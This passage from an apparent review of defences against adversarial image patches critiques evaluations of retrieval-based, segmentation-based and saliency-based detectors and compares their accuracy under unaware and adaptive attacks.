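Accuracy depended mostly on the examples. With only an instruction to look for patches, Gemini's accuracy was 58%, little better than guessing. In one test with 50-by-50 patches, accuracy rose from 58.5% with no examples to 89.8% with two and 93.8% with four. Similarity search alone reached only about 60%, so the language model did more than confirm a match.

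The group also tested 873 APRICOT photographs, all of which contain patches made to attack object detectors, and reported accuracies of up to 97.9%. If the accuracy covers only these photographs, a system that always reported a patch would score 100%, so the figure is weak evidence about false alarms.

The paper's comparison with an undefended classifier is also confusing. It gives ResNet-50 an undefended accuracy of 9.3% with 50-by-50 patches. But half of the test images were clean, and the network labelled 97.5% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy on the whole test set would be nearly 49% even if it got every attacked image wrong. The 9.3% figure therefore seems to cover only attacked images, while the detection figures cover both clean and attacked images.

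More importantly, Kazoom and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test patches out of the database. They used Brown and colleagues' method both to fill the database and to attack test images, so the defence may have been tested on patches it had already stored, or on similar ones. They write that unusual shapes remain detectable as long as their embeddings are similar enough to stored ones. That is reasonable, but they give no results by shape, so we cannot tell from the 98% figure whether triangles were harder to defend against than squares, or whether a patch with an outline missing from the database would get through.

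They acknowledge that the method needs a representative database and can fail when a patch blends into a noisy background. But a defender can add a newly discovered patch to the database without retraining anything.

### Attackers who are not limited to the collection

Variety is most useful against an attacker who does not know about the defence, for example someone who prints a patch from the internet. The APDE retraining suggests that a broad collection can help even if that exact attack is missing from it. An adaptive attacker is a different problem. Training on a collection C reduces the average loss over its patches,

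(1/|C|) · Σ L(P), for P in C

while the attacker looks for a single P that makes L(P) large, inside or outside C. A low average does not limit that maximum. Adversarial training comes closer to the right objective because it searches for a damaging patch during training, but its search is usually short and limited to certain shapes.

The RADAP experiments show that training on varied patches can do little to strengthen a defence. The researchers attacked the segmenter and the face-recognition model together, replacing the segmenter's yes-or-no threshold with a smooth function so they could compute gradients. The figures show accuracy.

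| Defence | Glasses, unaware attack | Glasses, adaptive attack | Sticker, unaware attack | Sticker, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 30.8% | 14.4% | 90.7% | 88.9% |
| RADAP's segmenter alone | 91.4% | 16.5% | 92.6% | 71.9% |
| RADAP with the grid rule | 84.7% | 82.9% | 91.3% | 91.2% |

The segmenter trained on varied outlines lost almost all of its advantage on glasses, and on stickers it did worse than Segment and Complete. A simple rule fixed this by dividing the 112-by-112 image into 64 cells of 14 by 14 pixels and blacking out any cell in which the segmenter marks more than 14 of the 196 pixels. The attacker then has to suppress nearly every mark in a cell, instead of just making holes in the output. The rule lowers accuracy somewhat when the attacker is unaware of it, because it also blacks out parts of the face.

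Even these results may overstate how well the defence works. The attack ran for 100 steps and could change each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far tighter limit than applies to a printed patch. Liu and colleagues describe a smooth replacement for the segmenter's threshold but not for the one in the grid rule.

In the APDE tests, adaptive attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete and weakened Local Gradient Smoothing, but PAD held up well. The researchers attribute PAD's strength to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute, and the relative strength of another defence, DIFFender, to randomness. These advantages may not last, because Digital Watermarking, an early filter, also looked strong until someone found a way round its missing gradient. The retraining experiments tested no adaptive attacks. They used patches from the collection,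 which the researchers had computed against object detectors rather than the retrained defences.

Zmask detects unusually high activity inside the network, and Jedi detects high entropy in the image. The researchers consider these properties necessary for a strong patch. If so, an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch, and they may be a better basis for a defence than training on many examples. But plain grey rectangles have almost no entropy and can still make a classifier fail if the attacker chooses their position well.

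Jujutsu depends on a similar trade-off. A patch must have little influence on the saliency map to avoid the box, but a great deal to force a label. When Chen and colleagues optimised patches for both aims, success fell from 99% to an average of 4.9%. The search was so slow that they used only 200 images and a rougher saliency map, and one patch still took about 18 days to compute. An attacker with more resources might do better. The trade-off is also much weaker in an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do. The patch then has no target label to carry into other photographs, so the researchers had to drop the test that checks for this. The modified defence restored the correct label in 55.2% of cases and raised false alarms on 44% of clean images.
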